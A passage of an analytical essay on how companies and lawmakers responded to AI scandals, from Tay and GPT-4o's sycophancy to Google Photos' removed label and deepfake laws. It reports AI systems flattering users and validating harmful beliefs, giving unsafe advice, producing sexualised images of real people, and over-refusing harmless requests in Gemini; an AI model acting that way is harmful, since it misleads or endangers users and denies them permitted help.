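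- **Yea-sayer (ELIZA) effect.** The chatbot agrees with something harmful that the user says, or responds badly to it. ELIZA was a 1960s program that turned people's own words back on them. The example is Zo: when a tester wrote that women exaggerate problems at work, Zo agreed.
- **Impostor effect.** The chatbot gives unsafe advice when someone's safety depends on it. In a 2018 study of voice assistants, a participant asked Siri how many drinks were safe with the opioid OxyContin and came away believing that drinking until ten o'clock was fine. The researchers rated the potential harm as death.

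Tay doesn't fit its category perfectly, because much of what it tweeted on its first day repeated its users' words, which is closer to what ELIZA did.

Dinan and colleagues also built tests that developers could run before releasing a chatbot. To test for the Tay effect, they used four settings, from pleasant small talk to deliberate attack, with 180 prompts in each. They justified the attack setting by citing Tay and an analysis arguing that designers must expect such attacks. In that setting, at least one detection tool flagged 36 percent of the replies from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and 23 percent of those from the larger version of BlenderBot they tested. These figures depend on imperfect tools. In a separate check, a simple list of offensive words caught only about 7 percent of unsafe messages.

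Their test for the yea-sayer effect was cruder. They gave each chatbot 510 statements of the form "women are unintelligent" and looked for rough signs of agreement in the replies, such as a positive tone or a lack of negation. At least 43 percent of every model's replies had a positive tone, but most replies also contained a negation, so it's hard to know how often the models agreed. The researchers wrote that, to their knowledge, little work existed on self-harm in conversational AI, although an earlier paper had warned that a chatbot might agree with a user who talked of hurting themselves.

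Researchers may have worked more on offensive speech because they could make progress on it, even though a chatbot that encourages self-harm is plainly more dangerous than a rude one. Dinan and colleagues argue that better data and modelling choices might reduce offensive output, whereas preventing harmful agreement and bad advice requires the system to recognise a dangerous situation from context, which the models of 2021 did poorly. Tay's fame did not stop researchers from seeing the other effects. *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) used the same three effects, with Tay as the best-known example of only one, and noted that the scheme had already inspired further research.

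### Lee Luda and the law that was ready

Dinan and colleagues left privacy outside their scheme, though they mentioned Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot that had just been accused of exposing personal information. Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, had launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old student. It attracted about 750,000 users in three weeks. Some boasted online of drawing it into sexual conversations, and it made hostile remarks about lesbians and other minorities. Scatter Lab withdrew it in January 2021.

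The story resembles Tay's up to that point, but Scatter Lab was fined for misusing personal data rather than for offensive speech. It had trained Luda on private messages that people had uploaded to its other apps, one of which analysed couples' conversations. In April 2021 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission fined the company 103.3 million won, then about $93,000. The commission found that users had not agreed to this use of their messages by accepting a general clause about developing new services, and that the company had also collected data from children under 14 without their parents' consent.

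Luda's offensive remarks drew public attention, and the commission then fined the company for the privacy breach, the harm that its law covered, much as Kingdon's theory would predict. The case also counts against a simple account of fixation, because a scandal about offensive speech led officials to enforce rules against a different harm. The breach affected users of the company's other apps, and the fine did nothing for the groups insulted by Luda's remarks.

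### Flattery and bad advice

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, even when the user is wrong or at risk. It is a broader form of the yea-sayer effect, and it became a public scandal in April 2025. On April 25, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained of absurd flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and names mental health and emotional over-reliance among the risks. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, repeats a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT supplied lines celebrating hunger.

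OpenAI put much of the blame on a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favor agreement. The new signal had weakened the one that limited flattery. Tay had also gone wrong by learning from its users, but Tay's users were hostile and wanted to embarrass Microsoft, while ChatGPT's were mostly customers who liked what they heard. Stress tests for coordinated attacks wouldn't find that problem. OpenAI admitted that its pre-release tests didn't include an evaluation for sycophancy. A few expert testers had felt something was slightly off, but the company launched anyway because its metrics looked good.

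This was a serious gap for a company with 500 million weekly users, and the yea-sayer effect had been in the research literature for years. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reported that OpenAI then concluded it should treat behaviour problems like any other safety risk. The change came after OpenAI's own scandal, as a sceptic about foresight would predict.

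Chatbot companies have also been sued over users' suicides. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had grown attached to a character on Character.AI's app. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in his family, that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, and that no one stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Adam died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update that OpenAI withdrew, so that update cannot have caused his death.

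If the Raine complaint is right about the flagged messages, detection worked but the response failed. Companies had given self-harm some attention. OpenAI's moderation tool had a category for it in 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and slides by Horvitz list significant physical or psychological injury first among Microsoft's sensitive uses. But a filter built to catch forbidden text naturally blocks it, which is a poor response to someone in distress. Changing the subject, as Zo did when bullying came up, is also a poor response.

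Caution after Tay may even have moved the risk to another company. Refusing to release a chatbot kept the risk out of Google's products for a while, but De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, who had pressed Google to release Meena's successor, left in frustration in late 2021 and founded the company behind Character.AI. Shazeer told the Post that engagement rose by more than 30 percent the first time the company applied user feedback. It is impossible to know whether Google would have protected a vulnerable teenager better.

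Legislators responded to the deaths within about a year. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to tell users regularly that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, imposes similar duties, adds protections for minors and lets people who suffer harm sue. SB 243 easily passes TRACE, since Garcia campaigned for it and its sponsor, Steve Padilla, cited her son's death. The evidence for ORDER is also fairly convincing, because chatbots had been giving bad advice for years without such a law.

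FIT is harder to judge because the laws are too new for good evidence on outcomes. The crisis protocol requirement addresses what the lawsuits describe. The reminders are less promising, because Character.AI already displayed a notice that everything its characters said was made up.

These laws show that self-harm did not stay neglected, and that Tay had not fixed legislators' attention on offensive speech. The warnings from 2018 onwards did go largely unheeded until there were deaths to cite. Tay may have contributed by leading people to think of an unsafe chatbot as a racist one. An explanation at least as good is that far fewer people confided in chatbots in 2018 than in 2025, and the harm grew with the number of users.

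### Grok repeats the original harm

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and apologised four days later. It blamed an update, live for 16 hours, about as long as Tay, that had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in the posts it was answering. The update had restored old instructions for Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was replying to.

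By 2025 developers had far better ways to prevent offensive output than Microsoft had in 2016, and ordinary ChatGPT users rarely saw it. Grok failed because xAI, founded seven years after Tay, had chosen to loosen restraints that other companies kept. Imprinting would predict something like this, since xAI entered the market when critics commonly complained that chatbots were too censorious. Lock-in explains it less well, because if early rules against offensive speech had become hard to abandon, a newcomer could not have dropped them by editing a few lines of instructions.

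Grok also complicates the complaint that companies have put too much effort into preventing offensive speech. The original harm comes back when a company relaxes its efforts, so some continuing effort is justified, even though blocking whole subjects was a bad method. Most of the sanctions were again based on laws that predate chatbots. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts the next day, mainly because they insulted President Erdoğan.

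## Case history: Google Photos and the removed label

Google responded to a racist error in its photo app by removing a single label, a narrower fix than that of Microsoft's Zo, which avoided whole subjects. Reporters have since tested the app twice, so there is a public record of how long the fix lasted and what drawbacks it had.

### The error and the fix

Google released Google Photos in May 2015. The app sorts pictures by what its software recognises in them, so a user can search for "dog" or "bridge" without labelling anything. On 28 June, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer in Brooklyn, found that the app had filed photographs of him and a Black friend at a concert under "gorillas". He told WNYC, in *Why Google 'Thought' This Black Woman Was a Gorilla*, that people have historically used the word to describe Black people.

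Alciné posted the result on Twitter, and NDTV reported that Yonatan Zunger, a Google engineer, answered within an hour and a half. Google then removed nearly everything related to gorillas from the app, including the label and the ability to search for it. NDTV described this as temporary, and Google said it was also working on longer-term fixes.

Zunger also said that the software had labelled people of all races as dogs, according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015). An overall error rate would count the two mistakes equally, even though labelling someone a dog is usually a silly mistake, while labelling a Black person a gorilla repeats an old racist insult.

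Two former Google employees later explained the failure to The New York Times in *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023). They said that the company had trained the software on too few photographs of Black people, and that too few employees had tried the feature before release.

### Two tests, five years apart

For *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), Wired loaded 40,000 images, including many of animals, into Google Photos. The app found pandas and poodles but returned no results for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey". It did find baboons, gibbons, marmosets and orangutans, as well as capuchin and colobus monkeys if the search left out the word "monkey". Wired then uploaded 20 photographs of chimpanzees and gorillas. Searches for "forest", "jungle" or "zoo" turned up some of them, but the rest were hard to find.

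A Google spokesperson confirmed to Wired that the company had blocked "gorilla" after the 2015 incident and was also blocking the other three words. It's hard to think of a reason other than the incident for a photo app to recognise pandas but not gorillas. The block therefore passes TRACE and ORDER more clearly than anything that followed Tay.

Wired also uploaded more than 10,000 photographs of faces from facial-recognition research. A search for "African american" returned only a picture of a grazing antelope, and "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white photographs of people of any race. It's unclear whether Google had blocked these terms too or its software had never learned them.

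In 2023 The New York Times used a much smaller set of 44 images, but compared four companies' products:

| Product | Most animals | Gorillas, other apes and monkeys |
|---|---|---|
| Google Photos | Found | No results |
| Apple Photos | Found | No results for most primates |
| Microsoft OneDrive | No results | No results |
| Amazon Photos | Found, with other animals mixed in | Found, with other primates mixed in |

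Google Photos had found baboons and orangutans in 2018 but no longer did, so Google had probably widened the block. A spokesman, Michael Marconi, said the company had stopped the app from labelling anything as a monkey or ape because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Google Lens, which uses a photograph to search the web, also did not name a gorilla, but it showed pictures of other gorillas. The newspaper took this to mean that the software recognised the animal and Google was afraid to label it.

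The New York Times test from May 2023 appears to be the latest published one. Google rebuilt the search in September 2024 to handle everyday language. The Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS*, an undated exhibit page, says the block was still there "nearly a decade later" but doesn't describe a test. It is therefore unknown whether Google Photos can find a gorilla in December 2026.

Google Photos still seems to block some search words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) describes a user's complaint that searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" returned nothing, even where the drug is legal. Searching for "hemp" brought up the pictures, just as "capuchin" had once brought up monkeys.

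### Why removing a label was attractive

An image classifier scores a picture on each label it knows, and the app displays the labels with high scores. If engineers delete "gorilla" from the list, the app can't apply it to anyone, however badly the classifier performs. Deleting the label takes almost no work, and one search is enough to check that it's gone.

A repair to the classifier is much harder to verify. If testers run the repaired classifier on n representative photographs of Black people and see no errors, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of one in a million would take about three million photographs. Even at that rate, a billion stored photographs of Black people would produce about a thousand insulting labels. Google Photos had 500 million users in 2018, so a billion such photographs is a reasonable assumption.

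Google could have tried a narrower fix, such as hiding ape labels on any picture in which the software detects a person, but the software might fail to detect people in the same photographs it mislabels. The New York Times notes that HP's face-tracking webcams had failed to detect some people with dark skin.

Fixing the problem also requires data, which companies have sometimes collected badly. In 2019 Google tried to improve face recognition on Android phones by adding more people with dark skin to its data. Its contractors reportedly targeted homeless people and students for face scans, which Google executives called "very disturbing". Face data from people with dark skin is still scarce. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) examined widely used face datasets on a ten-step scale of skin tones and found that none had a significant share of faces in the five darkest.

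Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and co-founded its Ethical AI group, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She argued that few people need to label a gorilla, and that the harm of getting it wrong outweighs that benefit. This is persuasive for a photo album. On FIT, the block stops the error that prompted it, and users lose little, except perhaps those who need the label, such as zoologists.

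It's harder to explain why a temporary fix lasted at least eight years. Restoring the label would please a few users and bring Google little credit, while a single repeat of the error would make news worldwide. That imbalance can explain why the fix lasted without lock-in in Pierson's sense, where switching becomes harder over time. Vicente Ordóñez, a computer vision researcher, speculated in 2023 that Google and Apple might already be able to tell primates from people but feared for their reputations if the feature failed again. If so, the scandal had a lasting effect because it made a second mistake far more embarrassing than the first.

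### Whether the restriction spread to rivals

Apple is the best evidence that a norm spread, because its photo app had no comparable public scandal. Its search results in 2023 were oddly selective. Apple Photos recognised lemurs, primates that don't feature in the racist insult, and found a picture of Gorilla Tape by reading the word on the roll. So Apple had not blocked searches for "gorilla", but its software apparently didn't apply the label to animals. An iPhone user had complained in 2019 that the app couldn't find monkeys, so the gap was at least four years old.

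Apple declined to comment. The Museum of Failure says that Apple copied Google's fix, but gives no evidence. The insult is centuries old, so a careful designer could have anticipated the problem without Google's example. Still, Apple probably learned from Google, given the match between the two products.

Results from the other two companies add little evidence that the restriction spread. OneDrive found no animals at all, so its failure to find gorillas doesn't show whether it restricted that label. Amazon Photos did return gorillas, though its imprecise search also returned other primates. Of the two rivals with informative results, Apple and Amazon, only Apple seems to have adopted the restriction. Companies may all accept that an app mustn't label a person as an ape but disagree about whether it should therefore avoid labeling apes altogether.

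### What the missing label left undone

Removing a label from Google Photos doesn't protect people who use other products. Years after the 2015 incident, Google's Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, according to a person who worked at Google at the time. Better testing caught the error, and Google fixed it before customers had the feature.

The shortage of dark-skinned faces in training data affected far more than one label. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They compared error rates for each combination of gender and skin tone. According to Balestri's *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned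 men but had error rates above 30 percent for darker-skinned women.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2019 and found that the companies named in the first audit had substantially reduced the gap. Amazon, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified nearly a third of darker-skinned women. Companies can therefore repair classifiers, and they seem more willing to do so when an outsider publishes error rates for each group, which the gorilla tweet did not do.

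Identifying a person is a different task from guessing their gender, and errors in identification can matter more, for example in a police investigation. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST examined more than 100 commercial face recognition systems and found that false match rates differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude.

The pattern is less uniform in newer systems. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, 2026) asked nine openly available models that handle images and text to rate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. After dropping one model that gave only two different scores, they compared the other eight by equal error rate, the error rate at the setting where a system wrongly matches strangers as often as it fails to match genuine pairs. On one benchmark, five of the eight models had their highest error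 rate for white people. Differences between ethnic groups were larger on a second benchmark. The best model's overall error rate was 5 percent on the first benchmark and 29 percent on the second.

Öztürk and colleagues warn that a model can look fair because it is bad for everyone. Their models were small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and much less accurate than dedicated face recognition systems, so their results are weak evidence about the systems that phones or border agencies use.

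Some current models also make a subtler version of the 2015 mistake. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) tested whether models that interpret images attribute personality traits to people in photographs. For the three darkest of ten skin tones, the models' average probability of answering "yes" was above the overall average on more than 80 percent of negative traits. Banning a label would not prevent this, because the bias is spread over many ordinary words.

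These harms meet the first part of NEGLECT, since unequal errors in face recognition are at least as serious as an insulting photo label. It's less clear that removing the label drew attention away from them. Google says it improved its technology by consulting experts and diversifying its image datasets, and Mitchell worked with the Photos team after the incident. But because Google never restored the label, users couldn't judge whether the improvements had worked.

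### Gemini's correction and its failure

In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot, and within three weeks it had stopped the feature from depicting people. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had received images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that the chatbot appeared to refuse to draw white people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024) explained that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that someone who asked for football players, or a person walking a dog, would see people of more than one ethnicity. The tuning failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

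The first fault came from applying a reasonable correction without regard to context, as a blocklist does, and the second was over-refusal. Raghavan doesn't mention Google Photos. The past "traps" he names are violent or sexual images and depictions of real people, so no document links this correction to the 2015 scandal.

Google first responded much as it had in 2015, by turning off the feature, because that is quick and certain. But far more people want to generate pictures of people than search their albums for gorillas. Google promised to test image generation of people extensively before restoring it, and by January 2026 its models were generating people again.

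Balestri then gave Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", and collected 400 images per prompt from each. Face-analysis software classified 95.9 percent of Google's 1,600 images as white and none as Black. It classified 96.9 percent of OpenAI's images as white and 2.4 percent as Black.

Balestri's results don't establish that Google removed the correction and the old bias returned. Balestri used Google's developer interface, while Raghavan had blamed tuning in the Gemini app, and there is no matching test from before 2024. The software's racial categories are also crude. Google's images had darker skin on average than OpenAI's, partly because the model often gave women blush and warm-toned make-up. Even so, a user who asks this model for "a person" will rarely see the range that Google said it wanted.

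In August 2026 users found that the AI summaries in Google Search gave different safety advice depending on a companion's nationality. *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (Euronews, 2026) reported that French media widely covered the accusations of racial bias. After Google said it had solved the problem, *L'IA di Google ha un problema di pregiudizi razziali* (Capoccia, 2026) reported tests in Italian of the phrase "I am alone with", followed by each of about 45 nationalities. The summaries still gave emergency numbers when the companion was Moroccan, Algerian, Nigerian, Palestinian or Albanian. They gave a similar warning for "a white person" and "a Christian", but not for "a Black person" or "a Muslim". Google may have adjusted the answers for the words most likely to cause offence and missed the nationalities, though the tests can't establish the cause.

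## Case history: deepfakes, from pornography to law

Deepfake software was free and ran on home computers, so no single company could contain the scandal as Google could by deleting a label from its own product. The early rules instead dealt with the videos and the people who made or shared them.

### The name and the first bans

The Reddit user who gave deepfakes their name first posted in r/CelebFakes, where people had for years shared Photoshopped pictures of celebrities in pornographic scenes. Fake sexual images were therefore an old harm, and the new software mainly reduced the skill needed to make convincing ones.

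The software was an autoencoder, a neural network in two parts. An encoder reduces a picture of a face to a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the face from them. The user collected many pictures of two people, then trained one encoder on all of them and a separate decoder for each person. Because the encoder had to work for both faces, its numbers came to represent what the two had in common, such as expression, angle and lighting. The user then ran each frame of the pornographic video through the encoder and rebuilt it with the celebrity's decoder, which produced the celebrity's face with the performer's expression.

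r/deepfakes, a forum for these videos, had nearly 90,000 subscribers by early February 2018. Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018) reported that Discord, Gfycat, Pornhub and Twitter had banned the videos within a week, and that Reddit followed on 7 February. The companies named deepfakes and acted within weeks of the publicity, so the bans pass TRACE.

They pass ORDER less clearly, because much of what the companies announced was already in their rules. Twitter's policy on intimate media would have excluded most deepfakes, as Vice noted. Reddit split an existing rule into one on involuntary pornography and one on sexual content involving minors. Enforcement changed more. Reddit also closed r/CelebFakes, which it had tolerated for years. DW's *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn* quoted a user who thought Reddit had acted "because of the attention on deepfakes and not their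 own morals".

The bans did modestly on FIT. They closed the main meeting place, but the people making the deepfakes had already moved to new Discord channels and their own websites, and the tools were still easy to find. Reddit left up several forums for non-pornographic face swaps, so the bans did little harm to legitimate users. Reddit didn't address political fakes until the run-up to the 2020 US election, when it banned malicious impersonation, according to Sophos' *Reddit bans 'impersonation,' but satire and parody are still OK*.

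### Which fear the first laws followed

Politicians in Washington worried more about elections and national security. In a 2018 speech that LexisNexis recounts, Senator Marco Rubio compared deepfakes with aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, and said a realistic fake video could throw the country into crisis. A House Intelligence Committee hearing in June 2019 was largely about foreign interference, but one witness, the law professor Danielle Citron, told the committee about Rana Ayyub, an Indian journalist whose enemies had spread a pornographic deepfake of her. That December Congress passed its first provisions on deepfakes, in a defence bill that required a report on how foreign governments might use the technology and set up a prize for detection research.

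Virginia was the first state to act, adding deepfakes to its ban on nonconsensual pornography in March 2019. The bill's sponsor, Marcus Simon, called deepfakes a tool for harassing people "who are most often women" (Potomac Local, 2019). The offence carries up to a year in jail but requires intent to coerce, harass or intimidate, so it may not cover someone who posts a fake for amusement or profit.

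Texas, by contrast, addressed elections first. Its law of June 2019 made it a crime to create and distribute a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. According to the sponsor's statement in the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2019), a total ban would probably be unconstitutional, so the bill was limited to "what may be its greatest potential threat", the electoral process. Texas did not make sexual deepfakes a crime until 2023 (Texas Public Policy Foundation, 2025).

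California passed two deepfake laws in October 2019. AB 602 lets victims of deepfake pornography sue. AB 730 banned deceptive deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election unless they carried a disclosure. Courthouse News' *California Gov. Newsom Signs Deepfake Bill Into Law* (2019) linked AB 730 to a viral video that made Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, appear drunk. Its makers had slowed down real footage, which doesn't require AI, so the video was not a deepfake.

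Deeptrace's audit, which put pornography at 96 percent of 14,678 deepfake videos, came out that autumn, after legislators in Virginia and Texas had voted. The count suggests that Virginia had judged current use better than Texas had. But the Texas sponsor was writing about a potential threat, which a count of existing videos can't rule out. An election is also hard to rerun, which is a reason to legislate early. Even so, the best political example of the period involved suspicion more than forgery. In Gabon, opponents of the ailing president dismissed his video address as a deepfake, which helped set off an attempted coup.

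Of the three earliest states to legislate, one addressed the notorious use, one the feared use, and one both. Congress addressed the feared use. This is poor evidence of fixation on the first notorious misuse, at least in the law. If anything, Texas did the opposite, protecting candidates four years before it protected women targeted by sexual deepfakes.

The election laws have lasted less well. AB 730 was due to expire at the start of 2023, while AB 602 had no end date, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two New California Laws Tackle Deepfake Videos in Politics and Porn* (2019). California later extended AB 730 to 2027. Political speech has the strongest protection in US law, and Packt Hub reported that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation criticised AB 730. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two newer California laws on election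 deepfakes, one of them on free-speech grounds. Minnesota's 2023 election law has survived so far, though the challenge to it continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reported that an appeals court declined in February to suspend it.

Even where legislatures pay equal attention to sexual and political deepfakes, laws on sexual deepfakes may outnumber laws on political ones because judges strike down fewer of them. Anyone who counts only the surviving laws could wrongly conclude that legislators were fixated on sexual images.

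### Four later scandals

**Fake nudes in schools.** In September 2023, more than 20 girls in Almendralejo, Spain, learned that boys they knew had used an app to make nude images of them. Girls at schools in New Jersey and Texas had the same experience that October. The apps needed only one ordinary photograph, whereas the 2017 software needed hundreds of pictures of each face. They mask the clothed part of the picture and have an image generator fill it in to match the rest. Users don't need to find pornography to copy from or know anything about software.

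One of the Texas girls, Elliston Berry, was 14. Her family spent about nine months trying to get Snapchat to remove the images, and succeeded after Senator Ted Cruz's office stepped in. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced the Take It Down Act in June 2024, and Berry campaigned for it. The Act passes TRACE easily, and the main duty it places on platforms, fast removal, directly addresses Berry's complaint.

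In January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post had more than 45 million views in the roughly 17 hours before X removed it. Within a week, senators introduced the DEFIANCE Act, a bill to let victims of such images sue. The scandal explains the bill's timing but much less of its content. The senators already had a model in the right to sue over real intimate images, which Congress had created in 2022, and a House member had introduced a bill against sexual deepfakes in 2023.

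**The Biden robocall.** That same month, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Eighteen days later, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers need consent to use them. The FCC could act that quickly because it was interpreting an existing law and had opened an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023. It fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million. A New Hampshire jury later acquitted him of state criminal charges.

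**Grok's "undressing" images.** From late December 2025, X users replied to women's photographs and asked Grok to put the women in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted the results publicly under the originals. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, and its total includes pictures of people in swimwear and some of people who may not exist. Even if the estimate is several times too high, it far exceeds Deeptrace's 2019 count of deepfake videos, although still images take much less effort to make.

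In mid-January xAI said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. By then regulators in Britain and California were investigating, and the European Commission opened a case later that month.

Grok also changed what legislators could target. Until then, most of the tools for undressing people in photos were obscure apps and websites with anonymous owners. Grok belonged to a well-known company that made the images, published them and could be taken to court for them.

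But several of the rules that followed were already under way. Minnesota legislators had introduced a bill against "nudification" tools early in 2025, after a man used a website to make explicit images of more than 80 women he knew. In December 2025, days before the Grok images spread, the British government had announced a plan to ban such tools. In June 2025, Parliament had made it an offence to create a sexual deepfake of an adult, but ministers brought that section into force only in February 2026. As with the Swift images, the scandal sped up work that others had begun, as Kingdon's policy window would predict.

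### How the main laws work

The laws differ most in whom they bind, which can be the person who makes an image, the person who shares it, the platform that carries it, or the company whose tool produced it.

| Law or bill | Whom it binds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act (US, 2025) | People who post images; platforms that host users' posts | Makes knowing publication a crime; requires removal within 48 hours of a valid request |
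| DEFIANCE Act (US, bill) | People who make, share or request images | Lets victims sue in federal court |
| Minnesota HF 1606 (2026) | Operators and developers of tools | Fines companies that let users "nudify" a photograph |
| Data (Use and Access) Act (UK, 2025) | People who create images or ask others to | Makes this a crime |
| Directive 2024/1385 (EU) | People who share images | Requires every member state to make this a crime by June 2027 |
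| AI Act, Article 50 (EU) | People and organisations that publish deepfakes | Requires disclosure |

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, covers both real and AI-generated intimate images published without consent. Its criminal ban on publication took effect at once, but platforms had a year to prepare for the duty to remove images. When a victim sends a request that identifies an image and states that it was published without consent, the platform must remove the image and identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this duty. According to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the duty covers websites, apps and services that provide a forum for users' content, and a platform that fails to comply faces a civil penalty of $53,088 per violation.

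To find copies, a platform can convert the reported image into a digital fingerprint, or hash, and compare it with the hashes of everything else it hosts. An exact hash changes completely if someone crops the image by one pixel. Perceptual hashes tolerate small edits, but sometimes match different pictures that look alike.

The Act's 48-hour removal deadline would have helped Berry greatly but done little for Swift, since the post that reached 45 million people was online for only about 17 hours. A platform could comply fully with the Act and still let an image of a famous person spread worldwide. The Act therefore passes FIT better for the private victims who prompted it than for celebrities.

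The DEFIANCE Act lets victims sue for damages and control the case. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026) lists damages of $150,000, or $250,000 where there is a link to sexual assault, stalking or harassment, and a ten-year limit for suing. The defendant must have known that the victim did not consent, or recklessly disregarded whether they did. Labelling the image as fake is no defence. But to collect damages, a victim has to find the person responsible, and that person must have money, which is unlikely if the culprit is anonymous or a classmate.

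The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill in July 2024, but it died in the House. The Senate passed the bill again on 13 January 2026, during the Grok scandal. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported on 17 November that it had stalled in the House. Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, told reporters that "the laws aren't protecting us". The House had still not voted in early December, and the bill will lapse if the House doesn't vote before this Congress ends in January.

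Sharing sexual deepfakes has been an offence under Britain's Online Safety Act since January 2024. The Act also requires platforms to deal with illegal content, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue. The 2025 Act also covers creation, so a man who makes a fake of a colleague commits an offence even if he never shares it. In early 2026 ministers added to their Crime and Policing Bill an offence of making or supplying nudification tools.

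**The EU** combines several laws. The 2024 directive leaves member states to write and enforce the criminal offence, and requires one only where sharing the image is likely to cause serious harm. The Digital Services Act makes the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks of their services, and the Commission used it to investigate X over Grok. The AI Act's disclosure rule, which has applied since August 2026, suits political fakes better than sexual ones, since a label doesn't spare the victim humiliation. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to add a ban to the Act on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and gave companies until 2 December to comply. The Act had no such ban when legislators finished it in 2024, even though deepfake pornography had existed for more than six years.

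### xAI against Minnesota

Minnesota's law is the boldest of these because it punishes companies for what their tools can do. It passed the House 132 to 1 and the Senate 65 to 0 (Minnesota House of Representatives, *Rep. Jess Hanson blasts Elon Musk's challenge of Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). A company breaks the law if it lets a user create a realistic image of an identifiable person that shows an intimate body part not visible in the original photograph. The state can seek up to $500,000 for each violation, and victims can sue.

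xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the law took effect. Its main argument is overbreadth, meaning that a law restricts so much lawful speech along with the unlawful kind that courts should strike it down. The company says the law could reach pictures of shirtless men and harmless pictures of people in swimwear. TechSpot also reported its example of a business whose users made 100,000 such images. At $500,000 each, that business could owe $50 billion.

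In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026), the Minnesota Attorney General's Office mocked xAI's description of Grok as a tool kindergarten teachers could use to make dinosaur colouring pages, and pointed out that the ban does not apply to dinosaurs. A later brief argued that states may act against the tools that let the images proliferate. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the US Justice Department had sided with xAI. By then, the federal government was enforcing the Take It Down Act against the same kind of image.

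On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had waited too long and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026) noted that he did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended the law while the case continues. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reported that the court's one-sentence order gave no reasons. Neither ruling settles whether a state can ban these tools.

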